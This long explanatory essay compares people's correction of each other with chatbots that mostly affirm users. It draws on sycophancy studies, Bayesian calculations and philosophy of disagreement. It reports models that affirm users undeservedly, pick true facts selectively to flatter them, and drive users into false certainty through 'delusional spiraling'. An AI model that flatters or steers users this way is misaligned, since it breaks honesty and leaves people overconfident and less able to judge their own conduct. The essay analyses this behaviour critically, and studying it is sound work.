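# What people lose when an always-agreeing AI replaces correction by other people

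## What is social correction, and how does a validating AI differ from it?

Social correction is feedback from other people that a belief or action is wrong. It may be an argument, open disapproval, or an unspoken loss of standing. Many people now also discuss their personal problems with chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language). Chatbot replies express approval of the user much more often than strangers' replies to the same questions. Whether this leaves people worse off depends partly on how the human feedback helped them.

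Suppose a woman promises to help her brother move house, then cancels an hour beforehand because she is exhausted. He is furious. She tells a friend what happened, and that evening she tells a chatbot the same story.

The friend may know something she doesn't, for instance that her brother had turned down a rental van because he was counting on her. This new information would matter whoever supplied it. The friend may also give a verdict by telling her that she let her brother down and ought to apologize. And he may penalize her for the lapse with a wince or a cooler tone, or by relying on her less the next time he needs a favor. These often happen together, but they don't always. A stranger can give a verdict without her losing any standing, and a friend can turn cold without explaining why, which leaves her to guess what she did.

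The chatbot has only her account to go on. It can still raise the possibility that her brother was depending on her, and it can give a verdict, but it isn't part of her circle and can't think less of her at the next dinner. If it validates her, it may be affirming a feeling (her exhaustion is understandable), an action (canceling was a healthy boundary), or a claim (her brother is manipulating her). The claim may be false, and she has given the chatbot no way to check it. The feeling can be understandable even if the action and the claim are wrong. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a case of wrongly affirming a claim, in which a model agrees that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side.

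Sycophancy is validation given because it pleases the user, whether or not the user deserves it. A single approving reply isn't enough to show sycophancy, since the user may be right.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When well-calibrated people are 80% sure they are in the right in a quarrel, they are in the right about 80% of the time. Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. Someone who is in the right in six quarrels out of ten, and reports 60% confidence every time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell in which four they were at fault. Someone who judges nine of the ten correctly but is certain about all ten is more accurate but overconfident. Good conduct is separate from both, since the woman might know that she wronged her brother and never call him, or apologize to keep the peace while believing she did nothing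 wrong. Accuracy is also hard to measure in quarrels because whether she was at fault is a matter of judgment, unlike whether her brother turned down a van, so researchers usually have to use a crowd's verdict in place of the truth.

### How much more often AI affirms than people do

The most cited measurement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. In the first of their studies they tested eleven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen, on three sets of prompts:

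- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from a Reddit commenter or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault, all of them posts where the verdict went against the writer
- 6,560 sentences describing a harmful or dishonest act, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

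On the advice requests, people affirmed the asker's action in 39% of the answers that took a side, and the models did so 48% more often. On the Reddit posts, the models judged the writer not at fault in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, though there is no human figure for comparison.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, has been read both as a relative increase and as a gap in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* used the first reading, "49 percent more likely", which would put the models at about 58% on the advice requests, where the human rate was 39%. The appendix to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists rates from 77% to 94% across the models, with a mean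 of 87%. That mean is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than twice as high. The 49 looks like a rough average of that gap and the 51-point gap on the Reddit posts. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* is consistent with this, since it ties the figure to the two sets together.

However, this result excludes most replies, which took no explicit side. The researchers left them out because human annotators could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality. The following shares are of all replies to the advice requests, for people and six of the eleven models.

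| Who answered | Affirmed the action | Objected to it | Took no explicit side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% |

Open approval varies a great deal among the models, and Mistral-7B approved no more often than people did. But all eleven models objected less often than people. Human advisers objected in nearly one in five replies, and no model did so in more than 7%. For a study of lost correction, this difference is arguably more telling than the headline result, which doesn't show it.

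The human responses in this comparison came from strangers and columnists, who had no friendship to protect, and the Reddit answers in the datasets were the comments that readers rated highest. A friend might affirm far more than 39% of the time, but the researchers didn't measure that, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend remains unknown. The zero on the Reddit posts also reflects selection, since the researchers picked only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer. Cheng and colleagues did check their result against the judgments of paid online workers, and it held.

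*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from an overlapping team, tested whether models that clear a Reddit poster might simply have different morals from Reddit. The team took 1,591 conflicts in which the forum had sided with the writer, had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view, and asked models to judge both versions. A model with consistent values, whatever they are, should clear one party at most. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the conflicts. The retold versions may be kinder to the wrongdoer than the facts deserve, which would explain some of these double acquittals but probably not half of them. The team also scored replies to the advice requests and found emotional validation in 72% of the models' replies and 22% of the human ones. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

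### Models released in 2026

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, on models that are now old. The closest study to a repeat is Klem and Peters's *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). They ran two parts of the ELEPHANT test on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use and through the websites that the public uses. Pooling four kinds of sycophancy, they counted 82% of ChatGPT's website results as sycophantic, 64% of Claude's, about 60% of DeepSeek's and 57% of Gemini's. The website figure was 10 to 18 points higher than the programming-interface figure for every model except DeepSeek, whose website figure was lower. The difference for DeepSeek was especially large in two-sided conflicts, where it cleared both parties in 82%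 of cases through the programming interface and 43% on the website. Since nearly all published tests use the programming interface, they may well understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter. However, the pooled rates include softened criticism, some of which is ordinary tact.

Other 2026 studies also found that the tendency persists, but their estimates of its size differ, mostly because they count different things. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) looked at economic and social choices, such as investing or sharing money. Its chatbot raised 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Fifty-four other models from eight companies were about as bad on average, with no clear trend over time. The first chatbot's advice still moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which shows that a reply can both flatter and inform.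 In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), ten models responded to twenty real conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most. The models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than about conflicts at work.

Anthropic's own figures are much lower. Its automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, though in 25% of those about relationships. The rate rose from 9% to 18% when the user pushed back. The company then trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a stress test on relationship guidance. Anthropic concedes that it can't attribute the drop to that training alone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026)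 reports secondhand on a separate company audit of later models, in which Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The 9% and 82% figures can both be accurate, because Anthropic sampled everyday requests for guidance and looked for a failure to speak frankly, whereas Klem and Peters used conflicts in which a crowd had already found one party at fault, and counted even indirect phrasing.

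None of these newer tests compared the models with people answering the same questions, so they offer little evidence on whether the gap with human advisers has narrowed. They are still good evidence that the problem persisted after the 2025 models.

### Why training on ratings produces agreement

Once a model can produce fluent text, developers tune it on human preferences, which they collect by having people compare pairs of replies or press a thumbs-up button. A second program learns to predict which replies people will like, and developers adjust the model until its replies score well on that prediction. If people rate agreeable replies even slightly higher, this adjustment pushes the model toward agreement, whether or not it is deserved. The rater is often a person in the quarrel, who is badly placed to notice that the other side is missing. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined the preference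 data that developers train on and found that it rewards sycophantic replies.

It is less clear how much people like flattery. In the *Science* experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, but only in comparison with replies that said they were in the wrong. When Yu and Rau tested several levels of support, participants trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most and lavish praise less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers had instructed it to flatter more. People seem to want agreement that sounds like an honest opinion, and models are good at supplying it. When a user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the reply called his conduct unconventional and credited him with a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

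In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash over the model's flattery, a cruder kind of validation. Scientific American reports that the company later acknowledged some versions had been "overly flattering or agreeable". Withdrawing the update dealt with the excess but not with the model's existing tendency to affirm users. Cheng and colleagues found that a version from November 2024 affirmed the user in 91% of the advice replies that took a side.

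### How many people take personal matters to AI

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five did (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Using a broader question, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found in May 2026 that 27% of US adults who use the internet had turned to chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. Its definition, given in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), covers advice on relationships and life choices as well as amusement. Of these users, 31% had consulted a chatbot about family issues, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*.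 That is roughly one online adult in twelve, close to Pew's one in ten.

Neither figure measures whether the chatbot replaced another person. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of a person. But 22% of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned also seeking help elsewhere, and the true share is presumably higher, since nobody had asked them. For many users the chatbot is probably a second opinion, which makes a big difference to how much correction they lose.

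### Friction as a teacher, or as a gag

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that friction with others teaches people perspective-taking and accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone. She makes this case in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary published alongside the *Science* paper. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American, adding that the more distorted the feedback people get, the less they know how to find their way in the real social world. On her account, the friend's wince is part of how the woman learns, and if she gets only the chatbot's reassurance, she misses practice at seeing the quarrel as her brother sees it.

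This is a causal claim, and the prevalence figures don't establish it. They show that chatbots seldom object, but not whether other people's objections were improving anyone's judgment.

On a rival view, disapproval mostly silences people. Someone who expects it leaves out the embarrassing part of the story or tells nobody. She may apologize aloud without changing her mind. Other people can correct only the faults she dares to mention, while a listener who never disapproves might hear about the rest. Cheng and colleagues themselves cite research in which people disclosed more to AI than to other people.

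Both claims could be partly true, because the friend supplied three things and each might work differently. News of the canceled van could improve the woman's judgment even if the cold shoulder only taught her to keep quiet. An apology would fit either claim, so to tell them apart, researchers have to find out what people privately believe after someone disapproves of them and compare that belief with some standard of who was right.

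## What can a person learn from a reply that is always approving?

Probability theory determines how far a reply from a source of known reliability should change someone's opinion, which is enough to work out how much a person can learn from a reply that is always approving. The theory can't establish on its own whether friends are good judges of a quarrel.

Take the woman who canceled on her brother. Suppose she honestly can't tell whether she was in the right, so she puts the chance at 50%. Her friend approves 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. (These are made-up figures, and real friends may do better or worse.)

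Over 200 quarrels like this one, she would be right in 100 and wrong in 100. The friend would approve of her in 80 of the quarrels where she was right and 30 of those where she was wrong. That makes 110 approvals, 80 of them deserved, so after an approval she should be 73% confident that she was right. He would disapprove 90 times, and she would be right in only 20 of those cases, so after a disapproval she should be 22% confident. If she adopts his verdict every time, she will judge 150 of the 200 quarrels correctly, or 75%, compared with 50% if she guessed.

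The likelihood ratio is the probability of a reply if she is right divided by its probability if she is wrong. The ratio for the friend's approval is 80 to 30, about 2.7, and for his disapproval it is 20 to 70, about 0.29. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. Even odds become 2.7 to 1 after an approval, which matches the 73% above.

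Whether the friend's disapproval changes her mind depends on how sure she was. If she starts out 90% sure she was right, his disapproval only brings her down to 72%, and she will still think she was right. A single disapproval from this friend changes her mind only if she starts below about 78%.

If a chatbot that always approves replaces the friend, it approves in all 100 of the quarrels where she is right and all 100 where she is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she stays 50% confident that she is right. A critic who condemned everything she did would also have a ratio of 1, so the chatbot's kindness isn't the problem. A very warm friend can still be useful. If he approves 95% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his approval raises her confidence only to 61%, but an objection lowers it to 11%.

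So she loses a signal that would help her tell which quarrels she should apologize for. She may also become overconfident. Suppose she hears approval three times and treats it as the separate judgments of three friends like the first. Three ratios of 2.7 multiply to about 19, so she becomes 95% confident even though she is still right only half the time.

The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, captures both losses on one scale. It is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where "right" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. Lower scores are better.

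| Who replies, and how she reads it | Confidence after approval | Confidence after disapproval | Right if she adopts the verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend | 73% | 22% | 75% | 0.19 |
| A chatbot that flatters in 30% of replies, correctly discounted | 63% | 22% | 68% | 0.21 |
| A chatbot that always approves, correctly discounted | 50% | never happens | 50% | 0.25 |
| The same chatbot, mistaken for one friend | 73% | never happens | 50% | 0.30 |
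| The same chatbot, mistaken for three separate friends | 95% | never happens | 50% | 0.45 |

Losing the friend's signal worsens her Brier score by 0.06, and believing the chatbot's flattery worsens it by another 0.20, so most of the damage in this example comes from trusting the chatbot. Because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, another measure would divide the damage differently.

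The second row describes a chatbot closer to real ones, which don't approve of everything. It flatters in 30% of its replies and otherwise judges exactly as the friend does, so it approves in 86% of the cases where she is right and 51% of those where she is wrong. The 51% happens to match how often the models that Cheng and colleagues tested cleared Reddit posters whom the forum had blamed, while the 86% is an assumption. This chatbot's approvals are less informative than the friend's, but its objections are equally informative, because flattery never produces an objection. Someone who suspects a chatbot of flattery should therefore discount its praise much more than its criticism.

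The false confidence also makes later correction less effective. If the friend objects after she has counted three approvals at full value, her confidence falls from 95% to 84%. Without those approvals, it would have fallen from 50% to 22%. The friend is equally accurate in both cases, but in the first she weighs his objection against approvals she mistook for evidence.

### Why an echo adds no evidence

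Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, called peer disagreement, of how far people should change their minds when someone equally well placed disagrees with them. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, treats other people's opinions as opportunities for improvement. He points out that people have incomplete evidence and make mistakes in reasoning from it. A chatbot can't supply the missing news about the van, but it could still catch a mistake in how the woman reasons from what she knows.

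Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. He argues that each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. His later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, adds the case of agreement. If I get $43 and then reflect that I got $43, I learn nothing further. If my friend also gets $43, I should become more confident, because she might have caught a mistake and didn't. This holds even when she is slightly less sure than I am. If I am 92% confident in a claim and learn that an equally good judge has separately arrived at 91%, I should go above 92%. An always-approving chatbot would have approved of $45 too, so its agreement gives the user no such reason for more confidence and is closer to her noticing her own answer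 a second time.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", on which people should give the opinion of someone they count as an equal the same weight as their own. In his general version, which also covers agreement, a person who has heard from an adviser should be as confident in a claim as she would have been beforehand, setting aside her own reasoning on the issue and supposing that the two of them would judge it as they did. For the woman, the question is how likely she is to be in the right, supposing that a chatbot that approves of everyone approves of her, and the answer is still 50%. Elga also notes that anyone weighing the views of many peers has to consider how independently they formed them.

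The clearest proof comes from Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, who asks whether a layperson should side with the larger number of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Call the claim H, the guru's belief in it X, and a follower's belief in it Y. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is a product:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

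The first bracket is the weight of the guru's opinion alone as evidence about H, and the second is what the follower's agreement adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 divided by 1, and neither he nor a thousand followers like him add any evidence.

Goldman then relaxes the example. The follower might agree only 80% of the time, or 40%, but as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false, the bracket still equals 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The same reasoning applies if the woman is the guru and the chatbot is the follower, so occasional disagreement isn't enough to make a chatbot informative. If a developer made one reply in ten object at random, users would find the chatbot less flattering but would learn no more from it than before.

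Agreement counts as evidence for a claim only if the second source is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Feedback needs to be independent in this sense. Goldman describes two ways it can be. The second person may have separate access to the facts, as another eyewitness does. Or he may start from the first person's reasons, look for what would defeat them, and agree only after failing to find it. A chatbot that has heard one side of a quarrel can be independent only in the second way.

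Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a test that ordinary people could use. One opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. If Chad copies an exam answer from Beth, anyone who saw him do it learns nothing further from his paper. Opinions can also be dependent when nobody copies. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut and one person judges it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and the one says female, an onlooker should be about evenly split, because the millions' matching judgments count as only one use of their method. By the same reasoning, a user who can predict a chatbot's approval before she types her story learns nothing from reading it, and she learns little more from three other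 chatbots if she can predict their replies too.

Barnett discusses one critic of this principle, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that dependent opinions often do carry weight. If Chad double-checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least satisfied himself that she was reliable, his agreement is worth something. That seems right, but it doesn't give a flatterer's agreement any weight. Checking makes Chad's answer partly independent, because he might have found a mistake. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's general principle is not always true and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The argument about the always-approving chatbot doesn't depend on a general principle about experts, so this objection doesn't affect it either. If the chatbot is certain to approve whether or not the user is right, the likelihood ratio of its approval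 is 1 by definition.

In practice, people fail to notice how much sources overlap when they share the same evidence, according to evidence reviewed by Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) in *The problem of dependency*. They also caution that independent sources are not always better. Several readings from one instrument can show that it is not just producing noise, and for some instruments this is worth more than a reading from a second one. But shared evidence is a problem with friends as well as chatbots. If the woman tells three friends the same one-sided story, they are judging the same incomplete evidence, and 95% would be too high even if each of them were candid.

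A person also can't judge a chatbot's reliability by how often it seems right. Elga describes someone who compares notes with a friend on a long series of horse races, without ever finding out which horses won. If she favors her own judgment whenever they differ, she will end up sure that she is the better judge, though she has learned nothing about how good either of them is. Someone who concludes that a chatbot is reliable because it keeps agreeing makes the same mistake in reverse. People seem to do this. In experiments covered in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

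A chatbot's reply should still depend on what the user tells it. She was there, and her account of the quarrel is the best evidence the chatbot has. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy and useful updating on what a user reports rely on partly overlapping components inside a model, so reducing one risks reducing the other. The chatbot should use her account as evidence about the quarrel without letting the answer she wants influence its reply.

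### When the examples come from the user's own theory

Real chatbots give reasons and examples as well as approval. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show why these examples may mislead a user even when they are true. They ask what happens to an ideal reasoner, someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, when a chatbot picks examples to fit her hypothesis and she takes them for a fair sample of the world.

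Suppose 100 women are each undecided about whether her brother is controlling or was simply relying on her. If he is controlling, 70% of the incidents between them will look controlling. If he isn't, 30% will. Half the women mention the first theory to a chatbot and half mention the second. The chatbot replies to each woman with an incident, which has a 70% chance of looking controlling if she mentioned the first theory and a 30% chance if she mentioned the second.

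Of the 50 who said "controlling", 35 hear about an incident that looks controlling and become 70% confident in that theory. The other 15 hear about one that doesn't and drop to 30%, so the group's average is 58%. The same happens in reverse among the 50 who favored the innocent theory, who end up on average 58% confident in it. Each group has become more confident, on average, in the theory it already favored. Yet across all 100 women, the average belief that the brother is controlling is still 50%, and it would be 50% whatever he was really like, because the calculation doesn't use any facts about him.

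If the incidents had come from the world instead, and he really was controlling, all 100 women would have had a 70% chance of hearing about a controlling incident. Their average belief in the true theory would have risen to 58%, including among those who started out defending him. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but it favors the truth only when it comes from the world.

To prove this in general, suppose people voice each hypothesis h\* with probability p(h\*), matching how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot then draws data d with probability p(d | h\*). The overall chance of seeing d is the sum of p(d | h\*) × p(h\*) over all h\*, which is p(d), the probability the user gave d before asking. Her average later belief in any hypothesis h is therefore the sum of p(h | d) × p(d) over all d, which equals p(h), the belief she started with.

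Her confidence in the hypothesis she voiced still rises, because the chatbot draws the data she sees from p(d | h\*), not p(d). By Bayes' rule, her average later belief in h\* is the sum of p(h\* | d)² × p(d), divided by p(h\*). The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so her average later belief can't be less than p(h\*), and it is greater whenever the data bear on the question. If the chatbot keeps drawing data from the theory she first voiced, she ends up nearly certain of it. The woman who voiced the opposite theory ends up nearly certain of that one, so the average belief across people can stay where it was.

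### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it. Many guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two", and look only at examples that fit their guess. In this version the rule was simply "even numbers", and an AI agent supplied further examples over several rounds. There were 557 participants in five groups, each with a different kind of agent. The shares who found the rule were:

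- 29.5% with random examples that fit the true rule
- 14.1% with a chatbot that tried to disconfirm the participant's guess
- 11.8% with an agreeable chatbot
- 8.4% with a chatbot that tried to confirm the guess
- 5.9% with an ordinary GPT model, given no special instructions

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one instructed to confirm. The researchers found the two statistically equivalent, within a margin of about 12 percentage points. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

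Between the first and third rounds, people's ratings of how likely they were to be right rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the ordinary one. They fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random examples. Among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot became 10.5 points more confident, while those with the disconfirming chatbot became 15.8 points less confident. The increase was clearly false confidence, because the task had a right answer and these people hadn't found it.

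Some of the evidence is weaker. The researchers had predicted that disconfirming examples would lead more people to the rule than confirming ones, but the difference (14.1% versus 8.4%) was not statistically significant. The ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap just includes zero. The comparison with random examples was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

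Dropout was also uneven. Confidence ratings are missing for 16.1% of the people who saw random examples, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. If the people who gave up were the ones who were stuck, random examples would look more effective than they were. This can't explain much of the result, though, because even if 16% of that group were also missing from the discovery figures and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. People may also have dropped out more often because they found random examples more frustrating, which would matter a good deal to a company choosing what its chatbot should do.

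Random examples beat deliberate disconfirmation, by 29.5% to 14.1%. This may be because examples chosen to disconfirm a guess still depend on what the user believes. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might get 2, 4, 8 in reply. This refutes her guess, but she could then try "even numbers in rising order" and need another refutation. A random set such as 48, 6, 20 rules out both guesses at once, along with others she hasn't thought of yet. If so, it matters more that feedback is independent of the user's beliefs than that it opposes them, and a chatbot that contradicted people on principle would be a poor replacement for one that agreed with them.

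The experiment doesn't establish this, however. A real counterexample should have destroyed people's confidence in their guess, but the disconfirming chatbot lowered it by only 21 points on average. Perhaps its examples often failed to contradict the guess, or people didn't notice when they did. In that case the experiment compared reliable random examples with an unreliable chatbot, and a more competent one might have done better. The puzzle is also abstract, with nothing at stake, and most people are much more invested in a theory about who wronged whom than in one about even numbers.

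### How a perfectly rational user can be led astray

Batista and Griffiths's reasoner doesn't suspect the chatbot, and a natural reply is that she should. Chandra and colleagues (2026) built a model that allows for this. They wanted to explain "delusional spiraling", in which chatbot users become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs over long conversations. In their simplest version, a user is undecided about a claim that is either true or false, and each round of conversation has four steps:

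1. The user states an opinion, at random but in proportion to how strongly she currently believes each side.
2. The chatbot receives some data about the world that bear on the claim.
3. It chooses what to report. With a certain probability, which the researchers call the sycophancy rate, it picks the report that will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it reports one of its data points at random.
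4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial, and the next round begins.

The trouble is that the last step feeds back into the first. Chance tips her slightly toward one side early on, so she is more likely to state that side next time, and the chatbot is then more likely to back it. If she treats each supportive reply as 1.5-to-1 evidence for her view, ten in a row will take her from 50% to 98%. She reasons correctly at every step, given what she assumes about the chatbot.

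In the simulations, users became nearly certain of the false claim more often when the sycophancy rate was higher. At a rate of 100%, the replies of a chatbot that can invent data don't depend on what is true. If the evidence for each side is equally strong, then by symmetry half of the users who become certain will be wrong, which is another form of Batista and Griffiths's result.

#### A chatbot that only tells the truth

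The researchers next tried a chatbot that could report only real data. This reduced spiraling, but the rate still rose with the sycophancy rate. The increase was already significant when the chatbot chose facts to please the user in only 10% of rounds.

Honesty isn't enough to prevent flattery, because a chatbot can choose which true facts to mention. Suppose each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and the user has stated the false view. An impartial chatbot would give her a fact supporting that view 40% of the time. A flattering one could find such a fact 64% of the time if it had two facts to choose from, and more than 99% of the time if it had ten. A chatbot that knows more therefore has less need to lie in order to flatter, and a long family history offers far more than ten incidents.

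In one of the experiments that PsyPost covered, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Validation mostly accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. If this holds generally, a company could remove its chatbot's gushing tone and most of the effect on users' beliefs would remain. Users might also find the flattery harder to recognize.

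#### A user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues then made the user aware that the chatbot may be flattering her, though she doesn't know how often. She starts out treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about the claim and the chatbot together.

Spiraling became much rarer at every sycophancy rate. On average over 10,000 simulated conversations, these users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. Those who found it very sycophantic stopped listening and stayed near 50%. But at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, users still became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above about 60%, spiraling became less frequent because the flattery was easy to detect.

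A chatbot that flatters only some of the time is harder to detect, because when it agrees with a user, it may be flattering her or she may be right. Since the chatbot is often impartial, she has some reason to believe she is right. An unlucky minority of users happen to see evidence that makes the chatbot look honest and the false claim look true.

When the two remedies were combined, so that wary users talked to a chatbot limited to true statements, spiraling was less frequent than among unsuspecting users, but it still rose above the baseline once the sycophancy rate reached 20%. Surprisingly, a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled wary users more effectively than one that made things up. The researchers suspect that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces for users to notice.

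It is uncertain how well the simulation describes real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents chatbots that attributed great significance to their users and sometimes dismissed counter-evidence, but a simulation can only show that a mechanism is sufficient, not that it was at work in a particular case. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, so she never gets a call from her brother or news about the van from a friend. The chatbot responds only to the opinion she has just stated. Actual chatbots are less narrowly focused. Conlon and Schwardmann's, for example, flattered people and still changed their minds.

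The same mechanism also occurs between people. Chandra and colleagues compare it to the yes-men around powerful people, and to co-rumination, in which two adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both become more anxious or depressed. A person who replaces a friend like that with a chatbot may lose little independent feedback.

### What a user who discounts the flattery still loses

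Suppose the woman knows the chatbot always approves and gives its approval no weight. She avoids false confidence, and her 50% estimate is calibrated, but she is right only half the time, while with the friend's advice she would be right three-quarters of the time. Her skepticism keeps her from being misled, but she still needs another source to improve her judgment. If she also consults the friend, she loses only the time she spent on the chatbot.

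Completely ignoring a chatbot that flatters only some of the time would be a mistake. With the one in the table that flatters in 30% of its replies, she could judge 68% of her quarrels correctly, compared with 50% if she ignored it. She would also lose its objections, which are as reliable as the friend's. The best policy is to discount its approval in proportion to how often it flatters, but the simulations of the wary user show that she can't easily learn that rate from the conversation. She could learn more by using the test from ELEPHANT, retelling the story from her brother's side.

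An outside source protects her only if she weighs it correctly against the chatbot. If she gives each of the chatbot's approvals as much weight as a friend's, two approvals outweigh one honest objection, and she ends up 67% sure that she was right. Approvals can also easily outnumber objections, because the chatbot is available every night and a friend who is willing to object may come along only once a month.

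This assumes that the friend's approval rates really are 80% and 30%. His verdicts are informative only because those rates differ. If he disapproved mainly when he was in a bad mood, or when he liked her brother better, he would approve equally often whether she was right or wrong. His likelihood ratio would then be 1, the same as the chatbot's, and she would lose no information from his verdicts by replacing him with it.

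## Does other people's disapproval track the truth?

Researchers can rarely test directly whether someone's friends object more often when she is in the wrong, so they have studied what makes people disapprove of each other and how people behave when they fear disapproval.

Adam Smith argued for relying on other people long before this research, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). A man who grew up alone, he wrote, could no more judge his own character than his own face, because he would have no mirror. Society gives him one, "in the countenance and behaviour of those he lives with". He notices which of his feelings other people share and which disgust them, and starts to examine himself. With practice he can do this without an audience, by imagining how a fair observer, whom Smith called the impartial spectator, would see him.

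Smith also distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. A man who bribes every judge may win his lawsuit, he wrote, but their unanimous decision can't assure him that he was right. If he had gone to court only to learn whether he was right, he would never have bribed them. Similarly, if someone picks a chatbot because it takes her side, its agreement can't assure her that she is right.

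Other people can also misjudge us, however. Smith believed that people would generally have to reform if they saw themselves as others see them, or as others would see them "if they knew all", but others seldom know all. He also thought that moral judgment goes wrong most easily when an indulgent observer is close by and an impartial one is far away. In wartime, for instance, citizens care only about the opinion of compatriots who share their hatred of the enemy, so they applaud an ambassador who cheats a foreign minister. By this standard, the woman's loyal friend and her furious brother are both poor judges of the quarrel.

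John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can correct their mistakes, but not by experience alone, because they need discussion to work out what the experience shows. He thought an opinion deserves confidence only if critics have been free to attack it and have failed. But he warned that social disapproval can stop this process. In the England of his day, he thought, stigma silenced people more effectively than the law did. It rarely changed their minds, but it made them hide their opinions, so nobody could correct the mistaken ones or learn from the sound ones. He also thought a person's own circle was an unsafe guide. Most people trust the opinion of their party, church or class, he observed, although the same causes that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

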